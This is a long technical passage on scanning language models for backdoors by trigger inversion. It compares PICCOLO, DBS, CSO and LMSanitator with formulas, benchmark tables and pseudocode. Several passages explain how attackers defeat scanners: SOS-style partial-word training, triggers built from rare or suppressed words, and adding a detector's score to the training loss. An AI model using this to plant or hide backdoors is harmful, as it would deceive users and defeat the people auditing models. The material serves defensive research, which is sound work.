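PICCOLO optimises two word vectors rather than trying to recover a long trigger in full. It takes the ten most likely words from each vector, or twenty if the model is a GPT, and inserts them, alone and in pairs, into the clean sentences. If any word or pair succeeds more than 90% of the time, PICCOLO reports a backdoor.

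Many phrase triggers would pass this check. One classifier in the tests had the trigger "discern knew regardlessly commentator ceaseless judgements belief". No single word or pair of words from it had a high success rate. The three words "discern belief commentator" worked together, but "commentator" ranked only 330th in the recovered word vector, so a search that included it would have to consider nearly six million sets of three words.

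For such cases, Liu and colleagues devised a word discriminativity test. For each candidate word, it checks whether the classifier relies on the same features of the encoder's output that reveal the word's presence.

1. Insert the word at random positions in half of a collection of sentences, and record the [CLS] output for every sentence.
2. Train a linear classifier to tell from these outputs whether the word is present. Its weights $\theta$ describe how the encoder represents the word.
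3. Draw random [CLS] vectors from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. In each vector, move one coordinate at a time through five values that span its range on natural sentences, and record how far the score of label $\ell$ moves relative to the score of the original label. The average movement for coordinate $i$ is the importance $I_\ell[i]$.
4. Compute $\theta\cdot I_\ell$, and report a backdoor if the result exceeds 170.

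The second step assumes that a linear classifier can detect single words. Liu and colleagues tested this on a pretrained BERT with 500 random words and 4,000 sentences per word, and the linear classifiers averaged more than 90% accuracy. For the seven-word trigger above, the recovered word "belief" scored 193. The highest score for the most likely word in a clean classifier was 119, for "ignite".

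The test measures a coordinate's importance by the size of a movement, so importance is never negative and doesn't show whether raising the coordinate favours the suspected label or works against it. A trigger word that acts by lowering important coordinates would have negative weights there, which would reduce its score. Still, on 480 sentiment classifiers, half of them backdoored, PICCOLO found 213 of the 240 backdoors with the test and 145 without it, with almost the same number of false alarms.

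The other parts of the design matter about as much. The full method was 90.7% accurate on these 480 models. Accuracy fell to 81.9% when the search used tokens instead of words, partly because meaningless token strings flipped the labels of clean classifiers, and to 77.6% when GBDA's noisy softmax replaced tanh and delayed rescaling.

### DBS and the convex hull of all tokens

Shen and colleagues go back to single tokens and use no word list. DBS represents each position $i$ of the trigger as a weighted average of all embedding rows:

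$$\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,e(c_j),\qquad \alpha_{ij}=\frac{\exp(w_{ij}/\lambda)}{\sum_k \exp(w_{ik}/\lambda)}.$$

Here $e(c_j)$ is the embedding of token $j$, $w_{ij}$ are the scores that the optimiser adjusts, and $\lambda$ is the temperature. The weights $\alpha_{ij}$ are computed with a softmax, which makes them positive with a sum of 1. The set of all such weighted averages is the convex hull of the token embeddings, the smallest region without gaps or dents that contains them all. DBS looks for ten trigger tokens at once, so with BERT's vocabulary it optimises $10\times 30{,}522=305{,}220$ variables, compared with about 14,000 for PICCOLO's two word vectors. Optimising DBS's variables replaces a search over roughly $7\times10^{44}$ possible sequences of ten tokens.

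A search confined to the convex hull of the token embeddings can still return an average of thousands of tokens, which is as unlike the network's normal inputs as an unconstrained embedding. Shen and colleagues ran the search at a fixed temperature on a backdoored and a clean sentiment classifier, and the loss became extremely small for both. A scanner that relied on this loss would flag nearly every model.

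The temperature controls how evenly the softmax spreads the weight. For three tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the weights are as follows.

| Temperature | First token | Second token | Third token | Slope for the first token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.506 | 0.307 | 0.186 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 | 0.223 |
| 0.1 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | 0.000000002 | 0.0005 |

For example, at a temperature of 2, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 1, 0.5 and 0. Their exponentials are 2.718, 1.649 and 1, which add up to 5.367, so the first token's weight is $2.718/5.367=0.506$. At a temperature of 0.1, the divided scores are 20, 10 and 0, and the first token gets nearly all the weight. A low temperature therefore gives a result very close to a real token.

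The last column shows why a search shouldn't start at a low temperature. It gives the change in the first token's weight per unit change in its score, $\alpha(1-\alpha)/\lambda$. At $\lambda = 0.1$ this slope is almost zero, so small changes to the scores have no visible effect, and the local gradient doesn't indicate where the steep regions that lead to other tokens are. The optimiser therefore tends to stay with whichever token was ahead at the start.

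A real vocabulary needs a lower temperature than this small example suggests. If one token leads by 1 and the other 30,521 are tied, its weight is $1/(1+30{,}521\,e^{-1/\lambda})$, which is about 0.0001 at a temperature of 1, 0.42 at 0.1 and above 0.999 at 0.05. The optimiser can instead widen the lead, but at a temperature of 1, a token needs to be about 10.3 ahead of all the others to hold half the weight.

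### Cooling and rollback

DBS starts at a high temperature, where the loss is smooth, and lowers it gradually. At regular intervals, it halves the temperature if the loss is below a fixed bound. Otherwise, it multiplies the temperature by 5, up to a maximum of 2, and adds normally distributed noise (with a parameter of 10) to all the scores to get the search unstuck. It saves a trigger only when each position has all its weight on a single token and the loss is still below the bound. The run lasts 200 steps, using the Adam optimiser with an initial learning rate of 0.5. Shen and colleagues give no values for the interval or the bound, so anyone who reimplements the method from the paper has to choose them.

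Starting from 2, four successful checks bring the temperature down to 0.125. One failure then multiplies it by 5, to 0.625, which undoes about $\log_2 5\approx 2.3$ successes. Above 0.4, any failure resets the temperature to 2. About 70% of checks must succeed for the temperature to keep falling over a long run, so it stays in the smoother, warmer range much of the time unless the search has found something good.

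Rollback depends on recognising a bad solution, which is usually impossible in optimisation because the lowest achievable loss is unknown. Here, the loss for the real trigger must be close to zero, because the attacker has trained the classifier to give the target label whenever the trigger appears. A real token also remains a good solution at every temperature, since the search can always put all the weight on one token. If lowering the temperature makes the loss rise, the search was following an average of tokens that doesn't correspond to any real token.

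After trying every label, DBS keeps the trigger with the smallest loss and reports a backdoor if that loss is below a threshold. Shen and colleagues fitted this threshold on a quarter of the training models for each task, so they needed models already known to be clean or backdoored. They also used different thresholds for different attacks, 0.3 for two that hide the trigger in sentence structure or word choice and 1 for SOS, which is described below.

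Removing cooling from the schedule caused more false alarms, while removing rollback caused more missed backdoors. Shen and colleagues tested each version on 20 backdoored and 20 clean models for each of three tasks. The full DBS method found 85–95% of the backdoors, and at least 94% of its alarms were correct. Without cooling, it still found at least 90% of the backdoors, but only 56–58% of its alarms were correct. Without rollback, at least 93% of its alarms were correct, but it found only 70–80% of the backdoors.

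### How well the scanners detect backdoors

Liu and colleagues tested PICCOLO on 3,839 models, 1,907 clean and 1,932 backdoored. Of these, 3,256 came from three rounds of TrojAI, a competition run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA. The organisers publish large sets of models, half of them backdoored, and contestants have to identify the backdoored ones. The three rounds covered sentiment analysis and name recognition. Liu and colleagues trained the other 583 models themselves, following two attacks with hidden triggers and the tests of an earlier scanner, T-Miner. They compared PICCOLO with GBDA and T-Miner on the sentiment models.

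Shen and colleagues tested DBS on TrojAI rounds 6 to 8, which include question answering, and on 120 models with three stealthier attacks. Their introduction reports 1,584 TrojAI models, but their results section reports 1,548, which matches the total of 528 sentiment, 540 name-recognition and 480 question-answering models. They compared DBS with T-Miner, a genetic algorithm and two adapted methods, UAT and ASCC, but not with GBDA.

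Both papers used the test set of round 6, which consists of 480 sentiment classifiers.

| Scanner | How it looks for a trigger | Accuracy | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBS | Softmax over all tokens, with cooling and rollback | 95.4% | Shen and colleagues |
| PICCOLO | Word probabilities and the discriminativity test | 90.7% | Liu and colleagues |
| UAT | Swaps in the tokens that a gradient estimate favours | 85.4% | Shen and colleagues |
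| Genetic algorithm | Mutates and recombines token sequences | 79.8% | Shen and colleagues |
| ASCC | Softmax over all tokens with a penalty for spreading the weight | 76.6% | Shen and colleagues |
| GBDA | Softmax over all tokens with random noise | 69.8% | Liu and colleagues |
| T-Miner | Trains a text generator to insert words that change the label | 52.0% | Both |

The genetic algorithm and T-Miner were slow, so both teams ran the slow methods on only a sample of the models. T-Miner was hardly better than guessing on these Transformers, although it reached 88.3% on the older type of network it was designed for. On the other two tasks, DBS scored 91.6% and 90.5%. UAT was close on name recognition, at 89.7%, but scored only 78.3% on question answering.

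Backdoors with long triggers were the hardest to detect. In round 5, where some triggers were natural sentences, PICCOLO detected 96% of the backdoors triggered by a single character, 83% of those triggered by a word and 68% of those triggered by a phrase or sentence. It missed most of the models whose trigger was one particular 31-word sentence. It detected 93% of the models with several triggers, since finding any one of them is enough.

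In the SOS attack, the attacker also trains the model on correctly labeled sentences that contain only some of the trigger words, so the backdoor responds only to the complete set. This shrinks the region of low loss around the trigger that DBS uses to guide its search. DBS's accuracy was 87.5% on SOS, compared with 95% and 100% on the other two stealthy attacks. An attacker can also prevent training from reducing the loss on triggered text to zero. With a moderate setting, the triggers still worked 79–85% of the time, and DBS classified 80–85% of the models correctly. A stronger setting reduced DBS's accuracy to 55–65%, but the triggers then worked only about half the time.

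### Detecting a backdoor without finding its trigger

All these percentages measure how well a scanner tells backdoored models from clean ones, which is easier than naming the trigger. Liu and colleagues also examined the words that PICCOLO recovered from 24 backdoored models. At least one real trigger word was among the top ten candidates for 10 of the 12 models based on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, and among the top twenty for 10 of the 12 GPT models. GBDA placed a trigger word in the top twenty for only three models of each type, and T-Miner did so for none.

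An imperfectly recovered trigger can still be useful. Shen and colleagues retrained 60 backdoored models to give the correct label when the trigger recovered by DBS was present. The success rate of the real triggers fell from more than 95% on each task to less than 10%. But searching a training set for poisoned text, or warning others about a trigger, requires the actual words.

Later comparisons show that the search often fails to find the real trigger. *Semantic and Precise Trigger Inversion* (Xie, He and colleagues, 2025) reports how many trigger words several methods recovered in TrojAI's sentiment models. GBDA recovered very few. DBS tended to find tokens near the real ones, and PICCOLO did better because it works with whole words. In one model the trigger was "tale", but the made-up word "marven" pushed the classifier more strongly towards the target label, so even a perfect search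 for the lowest loss would have returned the wrong word.

Their own scanner, SemInv, adds a penalty for insertions that make the text read unnaturally, as measured by a language model. It recovered more trigger words than the others, though Xie and colleagues list its accuracy in reconstructing triggers as a remaining weakness. It also detected backdoors slightly better than DBS and PICCOLO in their tests, with 94.2% on the round 6 test set. Shen and colleagues had reported a higher figure for DBS, 95.4%, so the ranking of the two depends on which DBS result is used.

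### Searching real tokens directly

The most successful recent searches on labelled models drop the relaxation and score real tokens. In *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) first score every token on its own and keep the best 20. They then try every way of adding another token to these, keep the best 20 again, and stop at three tokens. Every candidate is text that an attacker could type, so the search avoids the errors that rounding can introduce.

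Words like "magnificent" make a sentiment model answer "positive" even without a backdoor, so the score has to account for them. Li and colleagues first exclude about 3,000 strongly positive and 3,000 strongly negative tokens, then penalise candidates whose internal representation resembles that of ordinary sentences from the target class. They tested this on ten copies of Flan-T5-small, a small language model that they had fine-tuned to classify film reviews. Five copies were clean and five had the trigger "Tell me seriously". The token "seriously" was among the top five single tokens in all five backdoored models. The paper shows the complete phrase for two of them, ranked first in one and second in the other.

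Li and colleagues write that none of the earlier trigger-inversion papers they review had demonstrated that real triggers could be recovered. This understates PICCOLO's results, because its rankings contain real trigger words, though they don't show that it recovered whole phrases.

The same group developed the idea further and tested it on many more models. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CSO-LLM*, score a candidate $z$ for target class $t$ by

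$$J_t(z)=M_t(z)+\lambda\,C_t(z),$$

where $\lambda$ is now just a weight. $M_t$ is the probability of the correct label minus that of the target label, averaged over sentences from other classes, so a successful trigger brings it close to $-1$. $C_t$ is an average cosine similarity between two directions inside the model, one in which the candidate moves a sentence and one that leads from that sentence to a real member of the target class. A word like "magnificent" moves a bad review towards the good reviews and gets a high penalty. A backdoor trigger reaches the same label by a different route.

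In one backdoored Flan-T5-small, the token "Effective" had the best $M_t$, 0.241, while the trigger token "seriously" ranked 830th with 0.798. Their penalties were 0.327 and 0.100. With a weight of 50, the totals are $0.241+50\times0.327=16.6$ and $0.798+50\times0.100=5.8$. "Seriously" moved to second place, and "Effective" dropped to 2,354th. Nearly all of this change comes from the penalty, so the method depends on choosing a layer where triggers and ordinary class words point in different directions. Li and colleagues choose it by planting a known backdoor in copies of the suspect model and checking which layer shows it most clearly.

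They tested CSO on two sizes each of Flan-T5 and Qwen3, using film reviews and a set of questions in seven classes. Each experiment used ten models with the same trigger, and they counted how many of that trigger's tokens appeared in the triggers recovered from the ten models. The maximum count is therefore 30 for "Tell me seriously", which has three tokens, and 10 for "mb", which has one.

| Search | "Tell me seriously", out of 30 | "mb", out of 10 |
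|---|---|---|
| CSO, real tokens | 22–30 | 8–10 |
| UAT | 0–14 | 0–9 |
| PICCOLO | 0–6 | Not on its word list |
| GBDA | 0–5 | 0–1 |
| DBS | 0–3 | 0–5 |

The ranges cover all combinations of model, dataset and poisoning method. A count of 25 out of 30 refers to individual tokens, and means that the complete phrase was recovered from between five and eight of the ten models. Li and colleagues had to adapt the older methods to generative language models, which may have put those methods at a disadvantage. Still, the gap is large, and it agrees with Xie and colleagues' finding that DBS often misses the exact tokens.

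Searching one token at a time can miss a trigger with several parts, because the search discards it in the first round unless at least one part scores well alone. SOS trains the model so that no part works alone, and neither paper by Li and colleagues tests such a trigger. They did test an attacker who builds the trigger from words that the penalty suppresses. CSO found the backdoor in all ten models with the trigger "magnificent" but in none of the ten with "fabulous magnificent". The two-word backdoor was less stealthy, since other words of praise also set it off, with a median success rate of 42%.

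The method is also slow. On Qwen3-0.6B, CSO took 1,400 minutes per model, compared with 8 for DBS and 60 for PICCOLO. If scoring all single tokens once takes time $\mathcal T$, a search with $K$ classes and $N$ retained candidates up to length $J$ takes about $K\mathcal T\,(1+N\sum_{j=2}^{J} j)$. With two classes, 20 candidates and three tokens, this comes to 202 passes over the vocabulary. Li and colleagues had already reduced Qwen3's vocabulary from over 150,000 tokens to about 58,000 by leaving out tokens that aren't English text.

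### Triggers missing from the word list

PICCOLO searches over a word list, so it can't return a trigger that isn't on the list, however good the optimiser. The trigger "mb" was not on it. One table in *CSO-LLM* gives PICCOLO 0 out of 10 for recovering "mb", although the appendix explains that the test did not apply. PICCOLO could still detect many of these backdoors. On Qwen3-0.6B models trained on film reviews, it flagged nine or ten of every ten models with the "mb" trigger and none of the ten clean ones, presumably because it found other words that set off the same behaviour.

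PICCOLO is less reliable when the trigger is missing from its word list. In 2022, Liu and colleagues tested it against attackers who deliberately choose rarer words. They built 80 models with triggers from a list of 14,000 words and 80 with triggers from a list of 21,000, excluding the 7,000 words PICCOLO normally uses. PICCOLO's detection rate was 58% on the first group and 53% on the second. When they gave it a list that included the triggers, the rates rose to 83% and 87%.

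PICCOLO's word list could not go beyond 21,000 words because the graphics card ran out of memory. This limit seems avoidable. A full word-to-token matrix for 21,000 words has $21{,}000\times7\times30{,}522$ entries, about 4.5 billion. But both matrices in PICCOLO's formula are fixed, so multiplying them in advance leaves only $21{,}000\times7\times768$ entries, about 113 million. A longer list still wouldn't include made-up strings such as "mb" unless the defender added them, but DBS and CSO can reach any string the tokenizer can represent, as long as the trigger isn't too long and the defender hasn't excluded its tokens.

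### Recovery without class labels in 2026

Two papers from late 2026 recover trigger tokens from models that write text instead of choosing a label. *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026) applies CSO to summarisers with a backdoor that makes their answers longer. Across four models and two datasets, the search recovered 24 to 30 of the 30 tokens for "Tell me seriously". For "Briefly", which has two tokens, it recovered 14 to 19 of 20 on the one dataset tested, where the competing method found none. The search still relied on a known symptom, the length of each answer, which the defender could measure.

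The other paper, *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026), looks for trigger tokens without running the suspect model. The method subtracts the original model's weights from the fine-tuned model's and measures how strongly the difference in the early layers acts on each token. Every fine-tuning run amplifies some tokens, so the method compares each token's score with its scores in about five clean fine-tuned versions of the same model. For all 14 ordinary backdoors tested on two small language models, the top-ranked token belonged to the trigger. The defender must still guess the rest of the phrase, and needs both the original model and the clean fine-tuned versions. An attacker who knows the method can defeat it by adding the score to the training loss as a penalty, and in Khilar's tests this did not make the backdoor less effective.

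## Running token search on an unlabelled encoder

PICCOLO and DBS scan classifiers by converting token weights into embeddings, which the encoder turns into an output vector. The classifier then scores that vector against a suspected label. Only the scoring step uses the label, so a defender who has just the encoder can keep every step up to the output vector but has to replace the scoring.

| Part | With a classifier | With a bare encoder |
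|---|---|---|
| Token weights (DBS) or word probabilities (PICCOLO) | Weights times the embedding table | Unchanged |
| Main loss | Cross-entropy at the suspected label | Spread minus weighted displacement, $S(t)-w\,D(t)$ |
| Second, clean model (optional) | Should keep the original label | Reference encoder, as in the term $R(t)$ |
| Repetition | One search per label | Several restarts of one search |
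| Cooling and rollback (DBS) | Loss bound close to zero | Bounds that the defender must calibrate |
| Discriminativity test (PICCOLO) | Final check for partial triggers | Drops out |

Replacing the loss is easy because gradients reach the token weights the same way as before. Without labels, though, there is one objective instead of one per label, and every planted trigger is a possible solution, so the defender has to restart the search to find more than one. The defender can remove a known trigger's tokens from the vocabulary to keep a restart from finding it again, but this may hide another trigger that shares one of those tokens.

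### Calibrating the rollback test

DBS's rollback test relies on the real trigger having a loss close to zero. Shen and colleagues could assume this for a classifier, but the real trigger's loss has no such fixed value under the label-free objective.

An encoder whose clean outputs are already similar has a spread close to the minimum of zero even without a trigger. Displacement depends on the attacker's choice of target vector. Suppose every coordinate of the target is $+c$ or $-c$, and the clean outputs have a mean square of $m$ and are on average orthogonal to the target. Then the real trigger has a displacement of $c^2+m$. With $m=0.25$, this is 1.25 for $c=1$ but only 0.34 for $c=0.3$. Requiring a displacement of at least 0.6 would accept the first trigger and reject the second, although both make the encoder's output constant.

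If the bounds are too strict, every check fails, so the temperature stays at its maximum and the added noise keeps disrupting the scores. If the bounds are too loose, every check succeeds and the temperature keeps falling, as in DBS without rollback.

A defender can calibrate the bounds by inserting random token sequences into the probe corpus and measuring how far they move the outputs. In Zhao and colleagues' backdoored BERT, the trigger raised the similarity between sentences from 0.69 to 0.99. For output vectors of equal length, squared distance is proportional to one minus the similarity, so the trigger reduced the squared distance by a factor of about 30. With a gap this wide, the exact bound hardly matters. But the random sample may contain a trigger. If an encoder has six one-token triggers, 500 random sequences of ten tokens have about a 63% chance of including at least one. The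 defender should therefore base the bounds on a percentile instead of the most extreme value, and inspect any outliers closely.

The other way to set the bound is to plant a known backdoor in copies of a clean encoder and measure the values its trigger produces. Wei and colleagues did this for LMSanitator, with five backdoored models per architecture. The displacement they required ranged from 0.1 for the larger RoBERTa to 0.5 for the smaller one, so a bound tuned on one encoder may not suit another. The bound also depends on the defender's guess about the target vector. A defender who calibrates on vectors of $+1$s and $-1$s may set a bound that misses an attacker who used smaller numbers.

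### Losing PICCOLO's discriminativity test

PICCOLO's discriminativity test depends on how important each output coordinate is to the suspected label, and these importance values are undefined without a classifier. The defender must also drop the term in PICCOLO's search loss that uses them. The defender can still train a linear model to detect a word from the encoder's output, but success is weak evidence that the word is a trigger, because Liu and colleagues could do the same for ordinary words in a clean BERT.

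Losing the test matters because it accounted for about a third of PICCOLO's detections on sentiment models. On a bare encoder, finding a single word from a long trigger is no longer enough for detection, so the defender has to recover as much of the trigger as it takes to determine the output.

### The adapted procedure

The following procedure combines published parts, but nobody appears to have published the combination or measured how well it works. It follows DBS and uses Shen and colleagues' values for the temperature and the number of steps.

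```
Input: encoder f, embedding table M, clean sentences X,
       trigger length m, displacement weight w,
       bounds s_max (spread) and d_min (displacement)

Store f(x) for every x in X
found = empty list

For each restart:
    W = random scores (m rows, one column per token)
    Exclude the tokens of all triggers in found
    T = 2
    For step = 1 to 200:
        A = softmax(W / T), row by row
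        Insert the embeddings A·M into a batch of sentences
        S = mean distance between outputs of different sentences
        D = mean distance from each output to its clean output
        Update W to reduce S - w·D
        Every k steps:
            t = top token of each row of A, written out as text
            If t meets both bounds on held-out sentences:
                Delete tokens from t while it still meets them
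                Add t to found and end this restart
            If S < s_max and D > d_min:
                T = T / 2
            Otherwise:
                T = min(5·T, 2) and add noise to W
```

Unlike DBS, this version rounds to the top tokens at every check, which takes a few extra passes through the encoder but can find a trigger before the search has fully cooled. It tests the result as text because some token sequences cannot be typed. For example, BERT's token "##f" continues a word, so if a recovered sequence begins with it, the "f" attaches to the preceding word.

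Deleting tokens matters because a ten-token insertion can contain a one-token trigger and nine irrelevant ones, or two triggers at once. Wei and colleagues found that two triggers in the same sentence can produce a new output that resembles a mixture of their target vectors. Without the deletion step, a defender could mistake such a pair for a separate backdoor.

In a PICCOLO version of the search, the defender would replace the softmax with word probabilities and rescale them every 30 steps. At the end, the defender would take the ten most likely words from each of the two word vectors, giving 20 single words and 380 ordered pairs. The defender would then check the spread and displacement of these 400 candidates instead of counting flipped labels.

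### PICCOLO on twelve backdoored encoders

The closest published test still used labels. Wei and colleagues used POR to plant six backdoors in each of 12 encoders. For each encoder, they trained a proxy classifier on AG News, a dataset of news articles in four topics, and ran PICCOLO five times per topic, which gave 20 runs per encoder and 240 in total. They left out PICCOLO's discriminativity test because, in their view, it only works if the backdoor is in the classifier, and POR puts it in the encoder. For comparison, they ran 20 search loops per encoder of LMSanitator, which optimises a free embedding and looks for target vectors instead of triggers.

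| Encoder | PICCOLO runs that converged | LMSanitator loops that converged | Target vectors LMSanitator found, out of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| RoBERTa-base | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| BERT-large | 0 | 15 | 4 |
| BERT-base | 0 | 7 | 4 |
| DeBERTa-large | 0 | 11 | 6 |
| DeBERTa-base | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| ALBERT-large | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| ALBERT-base | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ERNIE-large | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| ERNIE-base | 0 | 4 | 2 |
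| XLNet-large | 2 | 20 | 2 |
| XLNet-base | 1 | 20 | 2 |
| Total | 8 of 240 | 93 of 240 | 33 of 72 |

PICCOLO found no true trigger. According to Wei and colleagues, its eight convergences were adversarial examples, meaning insertions that change the label without using the backdoor. LMSanitator found at least one true target vector in every encoder. However, its 93 convergences overstate its lead, because 40 of them came from the two XLNet models and yielded only four target vectors in total.

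Wei and colleagues attribute PICCOLO's failure to the shape of its loss. They plotted the loss around a correct trigger for an ordinary backdoor that targets a label and for a POR backdoor. With POR, the low region around the trigger was small and surrounded by peaks, so a search that starts elsewhere is unlikely to reach it. The corresponding region for LMSanitator was larger. They also argue that PICCOLO's word encoding adds layers in front of the encoder, which makes the optimisation harder.

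The plots support the first part of this explanation better than the second. PICCOLO used the same word encoding for both backdoors, so the encoding alone can't explain why POR was harder. The classifiers also differed. An attacker who targets a label trains the classifier to respond to the trigger, whereas the proxy classifier for a POR encoder was trained without the target vector and may place it close to a class boundary. That could also produce a small, steep region, in which case the label loss would be the cause. The plots also show only two-dimensional slices of a space with thousands of dimensions.

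### What the comparison leaves open

PICCOLO and LMSanitator differ in both the objective and the search variable, and Wei and colleagues tested only two of the four combinations. Their results therefore don't show that token search fails on these encoders.

| Search variable | Label loss through a proxy classifier | Label-free objective |
|---|---|---|
| Token or word weights | PICCOLO: 8 of 240 runs converged | Not tested |
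| Free embedding | Not tested | LMSanitator: 93 of 240 loops converged |

The adapted procedure belongs in the upper right cell. If it performed about as well as LMSanitator, the proxy classifier would be the cause of PICCOLO's poor performance. If it performed as badly as PICCOLO, the cause would be the restriction to real words.

The two methods also had different tasks. PICCOLO had to name the trigger, while LMSanitator succeeds with any input that produces the target vector, even one that resembles no word. PICCOLO may have been unable to name some triggers because its word list lacked them. Wei and colleagues' standard triggers are "cf", "mn", "tq", "qt", "mm" and "pt", which resemble the "mb" that was missing from the list in Li and colleagues' tests. Wei and colleagues don't mention adding their triggers to the list, although their plot around a correct trigger suggests PICCOLO could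 represent at least one.

The proxy classifier may also have left some labels without a trigger. If each of six target vectors received one of the four labels at random, an average of $4\times(3/4)^6\approx0.7$ labels per encoder would have no trigger, and about 18% of PICCOLO's runs could not have succeeded. That is too few to explain a complete failure.

Wei and colleagues did not run DBS. They argue that it differs from PICCOLO only in how it filters out local optima (solutions better than their neighbours but not the best overall), and that filtering is useless if the search never finds the best solution. They underrate rollback, which changes where the search goes next. Shen and colleagues plotted one run on a question-answering model in which DBS first settled in a region that did not contain the trigger, left that region after rollback and the addition of noise, and then found the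 real trigger. DBS could also represent "cf" as the BERT tokens "c" and "##f".

Later work has not filled the gap. AMDET also optimises a free embedding, which *Assimilation Matters* presents as a way to avoid the discrete search. Xu, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Backdoor in the Loop*, apply a "PICCOLO-style" inversion to document-retrieval encoders, but this also optimises a free embedding instead of choosing among tokens.

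Token search could work better here than in PICCOLO, because a label-free objective uses the whole output vector and doesn't depend on a proxy's boundaries, so the real trigger should score well. It could also do worse, because the search might not reach that trigger. Even with free embeddings, Wei and colleagues found the loss mostly flat, and when the larger RoBERTa contained a single target vector, their search converged in only about one run in 20. Every weighted average of token embeddings is also a possible free embedding, so a token search explores a subset of the same space and has fewer ways around a flat region. It may well converge less often than LMSanitator, though what it returns would be closer to something an attacker could type.

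### Trying every token

For one-token triggers, the defender doesn't need an optimiser at all. Inserting each of BERT's 30,522 tokens into 100 sentences takes

$$30{,}522\times100=3{,}052{,}200$$

forward passes, which are single runs of the encoder without computing gradients. In Wei and colleagues' timings, a classifier built on the smaller BERT processed 1,000 inputs one at a time in 8.4 seconds on a consumer graphics card. At that speed the sweep takes about seven hours, and much less if the card processes many sentences at once.

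The sweep can't get stuck in a local optimum, and it needs no temperature or rollback bound. It also solves the calibration problem, because the defender sees the spread and displacement of every token in the vocabulary and can look for the few outliers.

Screening every token on fewer sentences first reduces the compute further. Five sentences per token take 152,610 passes, and testing the best 1,000 tokens on 100 sentences adds 100,000. The total of about 253,000 passes is a twelfth of the full sweep and takes 35 minutes at the speed above. The five sentences should differ in topic and length, because the first round can only measure concentration if the clean outputs are far apart.

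The main weakness is that a short trigger may be more than one token. Wei and colleagues point out that BERT's tokenizer splits "cf" in two and ALBERT's splits "tq" into three pieces. A sweep over single tokens would find "cf" only if "c" or "##f" had a strong effect by itself. The defender can cover such cases by also trying short strings of letters. There are $26^2+26^3=18{,}252$ strings of two or three lower-case letters, so testing each one on 100 sentences adds about 1.8 million passes. These strings include all six of Wei and colleagues' standard triggers, as well as "mb". A list of whole words would cover rare words that the tokenizer splits.

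Trying every pair of tokens is impractical. There are $30{,}522^2$ ordered pairs, about 932 million, so testing each pair on 100 sentences would require 93 billion passes through the encoder, which would take nearly 25 years if run one at a time.

### Extending one token to a phrase

The usual compromise is greedy extension, which Li and colleagues use on labelled models. It keeps the best 20 tokens from the sweep, extends each with every other token, and repeats. On an encoder, the same search can rank candidates by spread and displacement.

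With a maximum of three tokens, the search takes as much computation as 101 full sweeps. This is half the computation needed for a two-class model, because there is only one objective. With 100 sentences, the search requires 308 million passes, which take about a month at the speed above. Using five sentences to rank the candidates reduces this to a day and a half.

Keeping several candidates is essential. In Li and colleagues' five models with the trigger "Tell me seriously", the token "seriously" ranked second, fourth or fifth by itself, so a search that kept only the best token would have dropped it every time. In one model, "Tell seriously" ranked eighth among the pairs, but the full phrase ranked second among the triples.

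Phrases were also harder to recover than single tokens in tests with known symptoms. In *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost*, both search methods recovered the one-token trigger "seriously" in every run. For "Tell me seriously", the weaker method recovered only 7 to 19 of 30 tokens, depending on the model and dataset.

Greedy extension misses a phrase when none of its tokens scores well alone. Suppose ordinary tokens have displacements of up to 0.1, and tokens A and B have 0.02 each but 1.2 together. The first round discards both, so the search never tries the pair. If both tokens look ordinary, the chance that at least one ranks among the best 20 of 30,522 tokens is about 0.13%. Liu and colleagues found a milder form of this problem with the phrase "discern belief commentator". A search that kept only the most successful word would have missed the phrase, because other words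 scored higher than "discern".

Most phrase triggers are probably easier than this, because training often makes part of the phrase work as a trigger too. Wei and colleagues suspect this is why LMSanitator detected phrase triggers slightly more often than single words in the larger RoBERTa. The evidence is weak, since in encoders with one target vector the detection rates were 80% for phrases and 77% for single words, a difference of one model in 30.

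An attacker can remove the partial effect, as the SOS attack does for classifiers. In POR, the attacker could add sentences with only some of the trigger words to the clean training text and require their outputs to match those of the frozen copy. Greedy extension would then have no partial effect to follow. A search over token weights could still work, since it adjusts all positions together and doesn't need any token to have an effect by itself. DBS did fairly well against SOS in Shen and colleagues' test, but they had labels and could choose a loss bound from known models.

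## Recovering the target vector with LMSanitator

LMSanitator searches for a target vector instead of a trigger, so its result doesn't have to be a word or string that someone could type. In their conference slides, Wei and colleagues present this as a new aim for inversion, in which the optimiser searches for an "exceptional output" instead of a target label.

LMSanitator optimises an input made of seven free embeddings, although Wei and colleagues speak of inverting the output. The search adjusts $7\times768=5{,}376$ numbers in a base-sized model and 7,168 in a large one. Optimising an output vector directly would reveal nothing, because any list of 768 numbers could be an output vector, and the numbers alone don't show whether the encoder produces that vector for many different sentences. When the search ends, the defender keeps and judges the output vector that the optimised input produces.

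Free embeddings worked badly on the classifier with the trigger "immensity", where the search found vectors that flipped the label without using the backdoor. Flipping a label only requires moving the output across one boundary. LMSanitator searches for an insertion that gives different sentences nearly the same value in all 768 output coordinates, which is much less likely to happen by accident. Because it can still happen, LMSanitator filters its candidates afterwards.

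### One search loop

A scan consists of many separate searches. Wei and colleagues call them fuzz loops, after fuzz testing, in which programmers feed random inputs to a program to see which ones make it crash. Each loop minimises a weighted sum of a distance loss, a diversity loss and a path loss:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_D+\mathcal L_{div}+0.5\,\mathcal L_P.$$

In outline, the procedure is:

```
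For each loop s = 0, 1, 2, ...:
    P = seven consecutive rows of the embedding table,
        starting at row 70·s
    rate = starting rate
    For up to four epochs:
        For each batch of 32 clean sentences:
            Insert P at a random position
            Compute the losses and take a gradient step on P
            If any gradient exceeds 0.005:
                rate = starting rate / 100
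        After the second epoch:
            End the loop if the displacement is too small
    If the displacement is large enough:
        Add the output vector and P to the candidates
Filter the candidates
```

The encoder's weights stay frozen, and only $P$ changes. The distance loss is the negative of the displacement $D$. LMSanitator measures $D$ with a frozen copy of the encoder, which receives each sentence without the insertion.

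The random position matters because an attacker wants a trigger to work anywhere in a sentence. With a fixed position, the search could converge on embeddings that work only there.

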